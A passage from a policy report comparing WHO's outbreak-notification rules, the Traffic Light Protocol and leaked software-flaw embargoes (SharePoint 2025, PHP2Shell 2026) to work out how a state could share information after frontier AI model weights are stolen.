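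The Independent Panel describes three ways the news reached WHO that day, all starting from public information. Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed WHO to ask for more information. A machine translation of one news story appeared on ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks, where WHO's monitoring system picked it up. The China office noticed the commission's bulletin. The table combines the panel's account with WHO's timeline.

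| Date | Event | Who received the information |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia | The city's hospitals |
| 31 December | A business news site reports one of the notices; the commission then announces 27 cases | The public |
| 1–2 January | WHO asks China for details and tells its network of outbreak response partners about the cluster | China and the partners |
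| 3 January | WHO requests verification under Article 10; Chinese officials brief it on 44 cases | WHO |
| 4 January | WHO tweets that there is a cluster of cases with no deaths | The public |
| 5 January | WHO posts a notice on the Event Information Site | National officials |
| 5 January | WHO issues its first Disease Outbreak News report on the cluster | The public |
| 9 January | WHO reports that Chinese authorities have identified a new coronavirus | The public |
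| 11 January | A complete genetic sequence of the virus appears online | The public |
| 13 January | Thailand reports a case in a traveller from Wuhan, the first outside China | The public |
| 14 January | WHO says at a press briefing that limited spread between people is possible | The public |
| 16 January | China shares a more complete list of case information at a briefing | WHO |

The restricted notice gave governments almost no advance notice, because WHO published its first public report the same day. Their contents also overlapped a good deal. According to WHO, the restricted notice covered the cases and advised states to take precautions against acute respiratory infections. The public report gave the number and condition of the patients, the local response and WHO's risk assessment, and repeated WHO's standing advice on such infections.

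None of the four triggers clearly applied on 5 January. WHO had not declared an emergency, and nobody had confirmed a case abroad. But the information had come from public sources and from China's answer to a verification request, so on the wording of paragraph 2 WHO did not need a trigger. Wuhan's bulletin had also made the event public, which met one of the conditions in paragraph 4. The Thai case on 13 January gave WHO good grounds for the international-spread trigger, and the declaration on 30 January satisfied the emergency trigger.

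### Whether WHO should need a government's approval

In May 2021, the panel criticised the Regulations as too slow. It contrasted the almost instant spread of outbreak news online with the Regulations' "step-by-step confidentiality and verification requirements". It proposed a new surveillance system based on full transparency. According to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, the system would let WHO immediately publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential without seeking approval. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair and a former prime minister of New Zealand, told reporters that concerns about sovereignty should not delay an alert about a dangerous new pathogen.

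The case for confidentiality is that it makes states more willing to report. A country that announces an outbreak may lose tourists and exports even if the outbreak turns out to be minor. In November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days of South Africa reporting the Omicron variant. A state that can tell WHO confidentially can get help and perhaps contain the disease before anyone imposes a ban. Most alerts never become global crises. PAHO analysed 74 events of potential international concern in the Americas in the year to June 2020, excluding COVID-19. Governments would probably report fewer such events if every report were made public immediately.

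COVID-19 is poor evidence for the argument that confidentiality encourages states to report outbreaks early. WHO first learned of the outbreak from public sources, and the promise of confidentiality did not produce an early report from China. But one failure is weak evidence of how often the promise works. Successes are much harder to count than failures, because outsiders may never hear of an outbreak that a state reports early in confidence and then contains.

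The chronology also gives the panel's proposal only limited support. WHO issued the government and public versions of its first detailed account on the same day, 5 January, so confidentiality did not delay publication. A right to publish would help only with information that WHO has, and WHO had not received the genome sequence. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, and scientists submitted a complete sequence to a public database on 5 January, but it did not become public until 11 January.

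The panel's findings about WHO's advice and the threshold for an emergency are better supported. It found that WHO had been "rapid and assiduous" in spreading the first alert but should have told countries to assume that the virus was passing between people. It also thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. Even after the declaration, most governments did little until March. Faster publication might have helped some of them, but it would not have made the rest act.

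States proposed more than 300 changes to the Regulations after the pandemic and adopted a much smaller set in June 2024. They did not adopt the panel's proposal on publication. The South Centre notes that the amendments give WHO no new powers. Governments disagreed about confidentiality and kept the old compromise, so paragraph 3 still requires WHO to consult the affected state.

### Article 11 applied to stolen weights

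If an AI agreement copied Article 11 and gave WHO's role to an international AI security body, State A would report its developer's loss to this body and not directly to other states. This would spare State A from sending a description of the unfixed software flaw to a list of governments that might include the thief.

Paragraph 2 would also fill a gap in the CPPNM, which restricts recipients' disclosure of information but not their use of it. WHO may use a state's report only to verify, assess and assist. An AI body under the same rule could use State A's description to help the software's maker write a fix, but could not give it to an intelligence agency. The rule would bind only the body, not the governments to which it sent method details under paragraph 1.

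The triggers for release are harder to adapt. An emergency declaration would work reasonably well as a trigger for disclosing the theft and the model's dangerous abilities, but it would be a bad reason to release the method of theft. A theft may be most serious before the flaw is fixed, when describing the flaw would also do the most damage. Declarations can also come late. On 23 January 2020, WHO's emergency committee split evenly over whether to declare COVID-19 an emergency, and several members complained that the rules provided no intermediate level of alarm.

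The counterpart of international spread would be confirmation that someone in another country has a copy of the weights. Police might find the files on a seized server, or a criminal group might offer them for download, and investigators who obtain the files can compare them with the original. If the thief runs the model privately, investigators may find nothing, because there are no sick patients to reveal the spread as there are with a virus.

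After a theft, both the stolen model and knowledge of how to steal one can spread. Ten new copies of State A's model would give health and police agencies more to worry about, but would not make it safer to describe the flaw. If intruders used the same flaw against a second laboratory, that would be a better reason to release some details of the method, because at least some attackers would already know them and the remaining laboratories would be in immediate danger. Under an AI agreement, the spread of the weights should therefore trigger the release of information about the model, and the spread of the method should separately trigger the release of information about the flaw.

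The trigger for failing control measures would cause the most trouble if an agreement copied it word for word. It applies when the nature of a disease agent makes containment unlikely. Almost every theft of model weights would meet this test on the first day, because the thief can easily hide another copy. The body could then circulate the entire report, including the flaw, before anyone had a fix. Drafters would have to limit this trigger to information that helps states find or shut down the stolen copies.

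The same trigger applies when the affected state lacks the capacity to act. After a weight breach, State A might be unable to compel a foreign software maker to repair the flaw, or a foreign data centre to switch off a stolen copy. It would then need help from a particular government or company. The body could send each of them the relevant part of the report without giving everyone the whole report.

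The closest equivalent to the movement of people and goods is wide use of the flawed software across borders. If laboratories in a dozen countries run it, all of them may need to disconnect it on the same day from machines that hold weights. This is close to State A's situation, and it is a good reason to name the product quickly. But wider use also gives anyone who learns the details more targets, whereas telling other airports about an outbreak at a busy airport does not infect more passengers.

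Describing an outbreak does not usually help anyone cause another one. The part of an outbreak report most like the details of an attack method is probably the virus's genetic sequence, and publishing the SARS-CoV-2 sequence in January 2020 mostly helped defenders. WHO published its first protocol for a laboratory test on 13 January, two days after the sequence appeared online. A full account of a software flaw also helps defenders, but an attacker may be able to exploit the flaw before most AI laboratories have installed a fix.

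In some cases, outbreak information could help an attacker. A well-equipped laboratory could use a published sequence to recreate a dangerous virus, and a report on a deliberate attack might describe how the attackers made or released the agent. The IHR cover such attacks, since they define disease "irrespective of origin or source", but none of Article 11's four triggers takes account of copycat risk. All four concern how far the disease has spread or how urgently other states must act, rather than whether potential victims can yet defend themselves. After a weight breach, that last condition matters most in deciding when to share details of the method.

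Consultation under paragraph 3 would also leave out parties with a lot at stake. WHO consults the state where the outbreak is happening, which makes sense because that state would suffer most from a travel ban. After a weight theft, much of the harm from careless disclosure would fall on other laboratories that use the exploited software. State A may care less about that harm than they do, since its own developer has already lost its model. The AI body should at least consult the software's maker before releasing details of the attack method, because the maker knows best when a fix will be ready.

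An AI body would also have fewer ways to learn of a theft on its own. Doctors, patients and local journalists notice outbreaks, and their reports allowed WHO to question China within a day. A weight theft may be known only to the developer, the thief and perhaps an intelligence service. The body would depend much more on the victim's willingness to report, so the case for confidentiality is stronger for stolen weights than for disease. The body would also often have no public information to check a victim's report against, or to prompt a question if the victim stayed silent.

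## The Traffic Light Protocol

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of colour labels that security teams put on messages to show how widely recipients may share them. Unlike the nuclear convention and the health regulations, it is not a treaty, and two teams can start using it without anyone's permission.

Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre created the Traffic Light Protocol in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. It spread among government and national response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks. TF-CSIRT's *De-Facto Standards for CSIRTs and other security teams* records that it was the de facto standard among European teams by 2009. But teams interpreted the colours differently, so FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, published a common version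 in August 2016 and replaced it with version 2.0 in August 2022. FIRST is an association of more than 840 teams and, according to SecurityBrief US, covers 115 countries. One of its working groups maintains the labels, and in October 2026 FIRST announced that the group had published optional examples of how to use them.

### The labels of version 2.0

Version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels, one of which, AMBER, also has a stricter variant. The sender chooses the label and has to make sure recipients understand it.

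| Label | Who may have the information | When a sender may use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it, such as the people present at a meeting | Acting on the information carries a significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, when the sender wants to exclude the organisation's clients |
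| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and among its clients who need to know | Recipients need help to act on the information, but sharing it more widely carries risks |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, though not through public channels | The information would make the wider community more alert |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The foreseeable risk of misuse is minimal or nil |

How widely a recipient can share an AMBER message depends on who counts as a client. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. For teams with national responsibility, the definition also includes their "stakeholders and constituents". If State A sends an AMBER message to another country's national response team, the team may pass it to any laboratory it serves that needs to know. Under AMBER+STRICT, the team could share it only within its own organisation.

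It is less clear what counts as one organisation within a government. FIRST's definition requires formal membership and common policies, which a ministry has, as arguably does a whole government. In Britain, the national cybersecurity centre is part of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, so a message marked AMBER+STRICT could stay within one organisation and still reach people whose job is to get into foreign networks. If the sender of a GREEN message does not define the community, recipients should assume it means the "cybersecurity/defense community", which is far too broad for anything State A wants to keep from a thief.

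A recipient that wants to share more widely than the label allows must get explicit permission from the sender. It can also ask the sender to contact the other party directly, as the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* suggests. The centre also advises anyone who passes an AMBER message to a client to relabel it AMBER+STRICT first. Otherwise the client could pass it to its own clients, who could pass it to theirs.

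The labels have no end date. A description of a flaw marked AMBER stays AMBER even after the software's maker publishes a fix, until the sender changes the label. State A could avoid this by writing a release condition next to the label, such as "CLEAR once the fix is published".

Version 2.0 renamed WHITE as CLEAR, added AMBER+STRICT, and defined "community", "organization" and "clients". It also let senders add further sharing restrictions to any label, which the 2016 text mentioned only under AMBER. It dropped the useful advice in version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* to exchange RED information by word of mouth or in person in most circumstances, which leaves no file to forward or steal.

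### What a label does not do

TLP limits how recipients share information but not how they use it. The 2016 text stated that FIRST had not designed TLP to restrict what people do with information. The current version omits that statement but adds no rule on use. It does give a purpose for passing on an AMBER message, which is to protect the organisation and its clients and prevent further harm. A national response team that gave State A's description of the flaw to its country's hackers would therefore violate the label. If the hackers worked in the same organisation and received the message directly, the text would not expressly stop them from using it.

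TLP also does not require recipients to encrypt a message or store it safely. Trusted Introducer's *CSIRT Code of Practice* covers some of this by requiring response teams to protect sensitive information against accidental disclosure.

TLP sets no penalty for breaking a label. In an August 2025 talk listed in FIRST's *Webinars and Online Training*, the Japanese security specialist Hendrik Adrian said that TLP has no clearly defined system of accountability and that teams usually deal with violations case by case. He recommended combining it with ISO/IEC 27010, an international standard that includes such a system. Under TLP alone, a sender can do little about a violation except stop sharing. Packt's *Threat Intelligence Sharing* advises against sending information to a recipient the sender does not trust to respect the label.

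### Limits on use: the Permissible Actions Protocol

A second set of labels, the Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP), covers what recipients may do with information. It first appeared in 2016 in MISP, a platform that security teams use to exchange data about threats. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2022), puts both a TLP and a PAP label on the operational information it shares, because an outsider who watches how defenders use information can learn what they know.

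PAP uses the same four colours. Under PAP:RED, recipients may use the information only for investigation and detection on isolated systems, such as searching copies of old logs. PAP:AMBER also allows passive use on ordinary systems, such as scanning them for an intruder's file, but nothing the intruder could notice. PAP:GREEN allows visible but non-intrusive steps, such as blocking traffic from the intruder's network address. PAP:CLEAR allows any lawful use.

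The difference between AMBER and GREEN matters to a laboratory that wants to block the intruder immediately. Under PAP:AMBER, ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions* rules out both blocking and submitting a suspicious file to an online scanning service that may share the results. Either could alert the intruder. But while the laboratory only watches, the intruder may still be copying files, so State A would have to decide whether keeping its discovery secret is worth that risk.

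ANSSI uses eight combinations of TLP and PAP. It recommends TLP:RED with PAP:RED when an attacker must not suspect that anyone has identified it, and TLP:AMBER with PAP:RED when several organisations need the same protection. It never combines TLP:GREEN with PAP:RED, presumably because it could not rely on a whole community to be that discreet.

PAP addresses exposure risk better than copycat risk. Read literally, PAP:RED permits only investigation, so it would prohibit a receiving state from using a flaw against a foreign laboratory, but it would also prohibit a laboratory from disconnecting the flawed software from its working systems. State A would do better to write its own condition that recipients may use the description only to defend their own systems, though this condition would be as voluntary as the labels.

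### Secrecy laws and sharing across borders

*TLP 2.0 is here* (Kopriva, 2022) notes that security teams need common labels partly because their own secrecy rules differ. FIRST lets users translate the definitions but not the labels, so that "TLP:RED" looks the same in every language.

National schemes can still differ. ANSSI lets the recipient of its own TLP:RED information share it with people in a legal entity who need to know, whereas FIRST restricts TLP:RED information to individual recipients. When ANSSI receives a foreign message with only a TLP label, it applies FIRST's definition, which protects the foreign sender. But a foreign team that applied FIRST's definition to a French message would restrict sharing more than ANSSI intended.

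Governments generally keep TLP separate from classification, their legal system for protecting state secrets. ANSSI states that TLP labels do not replace markings such as "Secret". INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, limits the protocol to sensitive but unclassified information. State A could use TLP for its advice to laboratories, but not for a classified account of its intelligence source.

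The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), issued in October, sets out the US government's position. Federal agencies follow the TLP labels on cybersecurity information that people, companies or other organisations share voluntarily, unless this conflicts with law or policy. The guidance describes TLP as "not legally binding". It mainly covers sharing with companies and researchers, who often provide the first signs of a threat, as Coker (2024), then National Cyber Director, explained in *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships*. The guidance does not mention notices from foreign governments.

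The exception for existing law is large. CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, says the labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information law or a 2015 Act that required federal agencies to share information about cyber threats with one another. A sender may therefore mark a message AMBER+STRICT to keep it within one agency, yet the law may require that agency to share part of it with others. If a journalist requests the message, the agency needs a legal ground for refusing, which the label does not provide. The 2015 Act provided such a ground for threat information from companies, according to GovFresh's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a summary of CISA guidance that asks companies to use TLP when they report AI security problems by email. A foreign state would need to check whether any ground covers its own notice.

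Response teams have worked across borders under these limits for years. After hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, US officials travelled there, and the Ukrainian government shared information openly with them. ICS-CERT, then the US response team for industrial systems, gave American companies an account of the attack and put the technical indicators in a separate TLP:GREEN alert on a secure website, so more people could read the account than the indicators. But Ukraine was a willing partner, and the indicators described an attack that had already taken place.

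### Leaks of labelled documents

In August 2016, a TLP:AMBER alert from the FBI about possible hacking of election databases leaked. Rosenzweig (2016), in *The Wages of Information Sharing Sin*, thought the leak perhaps did little damage and the subject might have deserved more openness. He worried more that such leaks would make the federal government less willing to share information with state and local authorities.

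A second case involved an AMBER advisory from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security about criminals who tricked remote workers by phone. A well-known security journalist published the advisory, and other news sites copied it. Jabbour, a security consultant, called this reckless, though he acknowledged that the advisory contained nothing highly sensitive.

A report from 2017 is probably another example. The New York Times obtained a joint report by the same two agencies about hackers in the networks of companies that run nuclear power stations. Perlroth (2017) wrote that it carried an "amber warning", the second-highest rating for the sensitivity of the threat, and POWER, a trade magazine, described this as a rating of the threat's severity. The colour was probably a TLP label, which restricts sharing and does not measure severity. Readers outside the security profession can therefore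 mistake such a label for a severity rating.

In all three cases, information intended for US organisations reached the press. AMBER documents go to many people, and any recipient who disagrees with the restriction can break it. None of the cases involves a foreign government secretly using a labelled warning to attack someone. That kind of breach would be much harder to discover than a leak to the press, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that it has not happened.

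The FBI kept using the labels after the leaks. Snow's *(TLP:AMBER+STRICT) FBI Shares IOCs Used in Consistent and Varied Targeting* (2025) announced one FBI report to members of WaterISAC, a security group for US water utilities. The report contained technical traces of attempts against the FBI's own public-facing networks, and the AMBER+STRICT label fits the exposure risk. But the announcement's title was public, so anyone could learn that the FBI had noticed the attempts. The public title of WaterISAC's *(TLP:AMBER) FBI FLASH Report* (2026) named a criminal group, although the text was restricted to members. State A would need a title that revealed neither the theft nor the software.

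### State A's notice with labels

State A could label each part of its notice separately. The flaw that the thief used still has no fix, so the table lists the exact description of it in the row for open weaknesses. The product's name and the advice to disconnect it stay in the row for method details.

| Part of the notice | Label | Recipients | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact and date of the loss | AMBER | National response teams and the laboratories they serve | Laboratories need to know which records to search, but publicity could expose State A's source |
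| The model and its dangerous abilities | AMBER | National response teams and the health and police agencies they work with | Agencies need time to prepare for misuse |
| Whether the leak is contained | AMBER+STRICT | National response teams | They need to judge the urgency, but the answer could help an intruder who still has access |
| Method details: the product's name and advice to disconnect it | AMBER | National response teams and laboratories that run the product | Laboratories can protect themselves without understanding the flaw |
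| Technical traces of the intruder | AMBER with PAP:RED | National response teams and security staff at those laboratories | Staff can search old logs without alerting the intruder |
| Weaknesses still open: the exact flaw | RED | Named engineers at the software's maker | The maker has to write the fix |
| Defences in place | None; left out | Nobody | No recipient needs them urgently |
| How the victim detected the theft | None; left out | Nobody | It would expose the source |

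State A should send the parts as separate documents. TLP allows several labels in one message, but a hurried official could forward the whole file. The national teams should also follow the Belgian advice and relabel the AMBER parts as AMBER+STRICT before sending them to laboratories.

The IAEA's draft guide warns that recipients can piece information together even when it is split across separate documents. A health agency that receives an urgent description of a model's dangerous abilities may guess that someone has stolen the model.

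The exact flaw is the hardest part of State A's notice to label, because laboratories abroad need the description but a thief could use it. The notice involves both a newly discovered flaw without a fix and a serious, undisclosed data breach at a large organisation. OpenClassrooms' course *Comply With Protocols for Using and Disseminating Information* suggests AMBER for such a flaw, so that security teams can prepare, but NCSC New Zealand's *Traffic Light Protocol* gives such a breach as an example of RED.

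Under AMBER, the national teams could pass the description to every affected laboratory, but any of the teams' governments might exploit it. State A could bypass the teams by writing directly to the laboratories under AMBER+STRICT, but a laboratory's government may have the legal power to demand the message, and the label would not override that power. RED would keep the number of readers small, but a laboratory's head of security could not explain the flaw to the staff who have to search thousands of machines.

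On balance, State A should describe the exact flaw only to the maker until a fix is ready, and give the laboratories the product's name and the technical traces. But a laboratory may then disconnect an important system for a week without learning why, and traces of one theft may not reveal another intruder who used the same flaw differently. RED would also be somewhat inconvenient for the maker, because each engineer who joined the work would need State A's permission to see the description of the flaw. If intruders began using the flaw against other laboratories, State A should send the laboratories the description under AMBER+STRICT.

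### Whether labels can work between rival states

The best argument for TLP is speed. State A could send a labelled notice on the day it learned of the theft, to people who already know what the colours mean. CISA regards TLP's lack of legal force as a strength, because the labels can work across organisational and national boundaries. A treaty with a handling clause like Article 6 of the nuclear convention takes years to negotiate, and a rival might never join it. The separate labels also let State A warn laboratories about the product before its officials agree on what to do about the flaw.

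Rivals have some reason to respect the labels, since their own laboratories may run the same software and would benefit from later warnings. Response teams in rival states may also share a professional interest in keeping networks safe. But these teams work for their governments, and a technician who intends to respect AMBER may still have to hand over the message when an intelligence agency asks for it. The personal trust that makes TLP work among colleagues does little to protect State A in that case.

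Plenty of evidence shows that security teams use TLP, but little of it concerns rival states. The countries that Rosenzweig quoted in 2016 as users of the protocol, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, were mostly allies or close partners of the United States. FIRST's wide membership suggests that teams in many more countries know the labels, but it doesn't show that they trust one another with information about an unfixed flaw.

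The labels could work for ordinary alerts and fail for this one because the recipient's incentives differ. Let *G* be what a recipient would gain by breaking a label, *V* the value of the future warnings it would lose if the sender cut it off, and *p* the chance that the sender finds out. A recipient that cares only about its own advantage has a reason to respect the label if *p* × *V* is greater than *G*. For a government that receives an alert about telephone fraud, *G* is close to zero, while *V* is considerable because alerts arrive throughout the year.

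If the receiving state exploited State A's flaw, *G* could be a copy of another frontier model. *V* would be small if thefts of frontier models stayed rare, and *p* would be low because an attack does not show where the attacker learned of the flaw. The receiving state could also secure its own laboratories before using the flaw against others. The calculation leaves out the fear of sanctions or retaliation, but that also depends on the chance of being caught. The argument that TLP fails when a recipient has a strong reason to break it is therefore convincing for the exact flaw. It is much less convincing for the product's name, which is less useful to an attacker and which laboratories need immediately.

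An agreement between states could keep the labels and make them binding. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* describes how FS-ISAC, a security group for the financial industry, has written TLP into its operating rules. FIRST also has a framework for more detailed sharing rules, and those who adopt it in their own systems can decide whether violations have consequences. States could similarly define what counts as one organisation, ban offensive use of a reported flaw and agree on penalties. These rules would deter leaks more than they would deter secret use of the flaw, which would remain hard to prove.

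## Software flaw warnings that leaked: SharePoint in 2025 and PHP in 2026

When a software maker publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. Makers of widely used software therefore often warn selected defenders first, so that distributors can prepare the fixed version, hosting companies can plan the installation, and security firms can write rules that block an attack. An embargo is the agreed period in which all of them keep the flaw secret. It normally ends at a set hour, when the maker publishes the fix.

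If State A described the exact flaw only to the software's maker, the maker would soon have to decide whom else to warn, and State A would have little control over that decision. Microsoft's 2025 embargo on SharePoint flaws and the PHP project's 2026 embargo both had problems at this stage. A recipient may have secretly used a warning about SharePoint, and the embargoed PHP information became public, partly by accident.

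### SharePoint and Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security firms technical details of flaws before Microsoft publishes its fixes, so that the firms' products can protect customers from the day the fixes come out. Members promise to keep the details confidential. Microsoft told Reuters in 2025 that the contract also bans members from taking part in attacks, and that the company suspends or removes those who break it. MAPP therefore has a limit on use and a penalty for violations, both of which the Traffic Light Protocol lacks.

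At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within an organisation. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, the security firm that ran the contest, told Reuters that Microsoft notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 7 July. Microsoft released a fix on 8 July, but it was incomplete. Intruders began to bypass it on a large scale on 18 July, and Microsoft started issuing better fixes on 20 July. Eye Security, the Dutch firm that spotted the large-scale attacks, counted more than 400 compromised systems.

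Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, and the Chinese government denied involvement. On 25 July Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through MAPP. Childs thought this was the most likely explanation, given the dates. But nobody has publicly identified a member that leaked the information, and in August Microsoft declined to tell Reuters how the investigation stood.

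The dates fit a leak but also other explanations. Attackers may have found the flaws themselves, as the contestant had. ProPublica reported in August 2025 that Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain SharePoint, which is another way attackers could have learned of the flaws. The wave of 18 July could have happened without a leak, because by then anyone could study the first fix, and a German security firm had announced on 14 July that it had reproduced the attack. Only the attempts of 7 July are hard to explain without inside knowledge or an independent discovery.

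Microsoft acted without waiting for proof, and confirmed on 20 August that it had restricted what some Chinese firms received. According to Bloomberg, the restriction applies to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. These members no longer get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack and can take little work to turn into a working weapon. Instead, they get a general written description at the same time as the fix. Such a rule lets Microsoft avoid accusing any particular firm, and would be easier for one state to apply to another for the same reason. The drawback is that an honest firm in China now protects its customers later than its foreign competitors do.

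Microsoft has confirmed one leak from MAPP. In 2012 it expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese firm, after demonstration code for a Windows flaw appeared online. The researcher who had found the flaw recognised his own work in the published file, so Microsoft had something to trace. A recipient that uses the code secretly, without publishing it, leaves no such file. State A could make each copy of its notice slightly different to identify the source of a public leak, but this would not reveal secret use.

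### China's two-day rule

The law behind Microsoft's restriction is a Chinese regulation on flaws in network products, which took effect in September 2021. Article 7 requires a product's provider to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report must include the product's name and version and the flaw's technical characteristics. These are largely the details an embargo is meant to protect, and the deadline will usually pass long before a fix is ready.

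*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with other government bodies, and that the information reaches the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. It is much harder to establish whether hackers have used any particular flaw from these reports.

As written, the regulation's two-day reporting duty applies only to the company that provides the product. A Chinese security firm that learns of a SharePoint flaw from Microsoft is only encouraged to report it. In practice, such firms also seem to be under pressure to report. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used by programs worldwide, and told the foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the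 company had not promptly reported the flaw to the government. A firm that saw this happen may well report a flaw it has promised to keep secret.

The wording suggests that a maker offering its software in China may fall under Article 7, in which case State A's confidential description would start the two-day clock. State A would need to ask the maker whether Article 7 applies before sending anything. The regulation also limits what Chinese laboratories could share in return, because Article 9 forbids organisations and individuals to give unpublished flaw information to anyone abroad except the product's provider. A laboratory in Shanghai could therefore warn the maker but could not warn a laboratory in London.

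As in China, governments in Europe can learn of a flaw before the public does. European law requires makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, although it lets authorities delay passing the warning on. The nuclear convention's promise of confidentiality gives way to national law. It could therefore offer very little protection under a rule like China's, because a recipient that meant to keep a secret could still have to report it within days.

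### PHP: who knew, and what got out

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on a web server.

The number of people who knew grew slowly at first. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a PHP core developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody could find a practical way to attack it. The security team could not agree on a fix, and the work stalled for months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm that was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. The foundation then began preparing a joint release with distributors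 and large web hosts. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) quotes Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation, as saying that close to 100 vendors were in the embargo by October.

The embargo fell apart in the last two days. The times in the table are in UTC.

| Time | Event | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers begin to circulate online, including in a forum post | Two critical flaws exist, they go back to very old versions, and a fix is near |
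| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it | The attack works against real targets, plus some further details |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes versions that contain the fix | The fix itself, in compiled form |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The hour set for PHP's official release | The fix and the technical notes |

The forum user had some facts wrong. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post gave the flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0, while PHP's own score was 9.2. The user later said they had not known of any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. If so, notice of the embargo was lost before the information reached the user, and an embargo, like a TLP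 label, can bind only people who know about it.

Even this limited leak forced the foundation to bring the release forward from 22 to 21 October (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). It could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix and many users would have had no easy way to install it. The video did more harm. The foundation said the video had "accelerated development" of attack programs (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). It saw several of these programs circulating that evening but found none that worked.

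### The dispute over the early release

Chainguard deliberately released the fixed versions to everyone early, and the argument about that decision matters to anyone writing a release trigger. After the leak, PHP's security team publicly reserved the right to publish sooner if details of either flaw became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that several security vendors in the group had confirmed exploitation by the evening of 20 October. He also pointed to how much was already public and how easily his own company had found the flaw, and argued that disclosure guidelines allowed an early release in these circumstances.

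Adermann replied that the reports described people probing the flaws and trying unsuccessfully to exploit them, and that Chainguard had acted without contacting the PHP team. Lorenc said he had told the group immediately. Barnes sides with the foundation and points out that no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing.

Barnes is right about probing, though Lorenc's case looked stronger a day later. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the forum post, so someone outside the group probably already knew of them. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the bugs themselves. But Amazon recorded an attempt, not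 a successful break-in, and Chainguard's release gave attackers more than six hours to study the fix while most PHP users could not install it.

The more fundamental problem was that PHP's trigger used the phrase "active exploitation" but did not specify whether a failed attempt counts, and other members could decide for themselves whether the condition had been met. The nuclear convention's withholding clause has a similar gap. State A should define its triggers by events that people can check, such as a confirmed intrusion at a second laboratory, and name one person to decide whether they have happened.

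### How defenders reacted

The leak did give defenders a day's warning. The European Union's response team and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare to install the fix at once. The EU team advised those who could not do so to consider taking their applications off public networks until a fix was available. Organisations could follow these instructions without an explanation of how the attack worked.

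Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived. A laboratory that received State A's notice might have the same trouble, so the notice should include a way to check whether a machine runs the product. Such a check would reveal nothing about the flaw.

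### How much exploitation followed

Early attacks were numerous but mostly failed. Mass activity began shortly after the official release, and the number of attempts had reached the millions by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). The next day, *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the attackers' success as limited. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported a mass compromise, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

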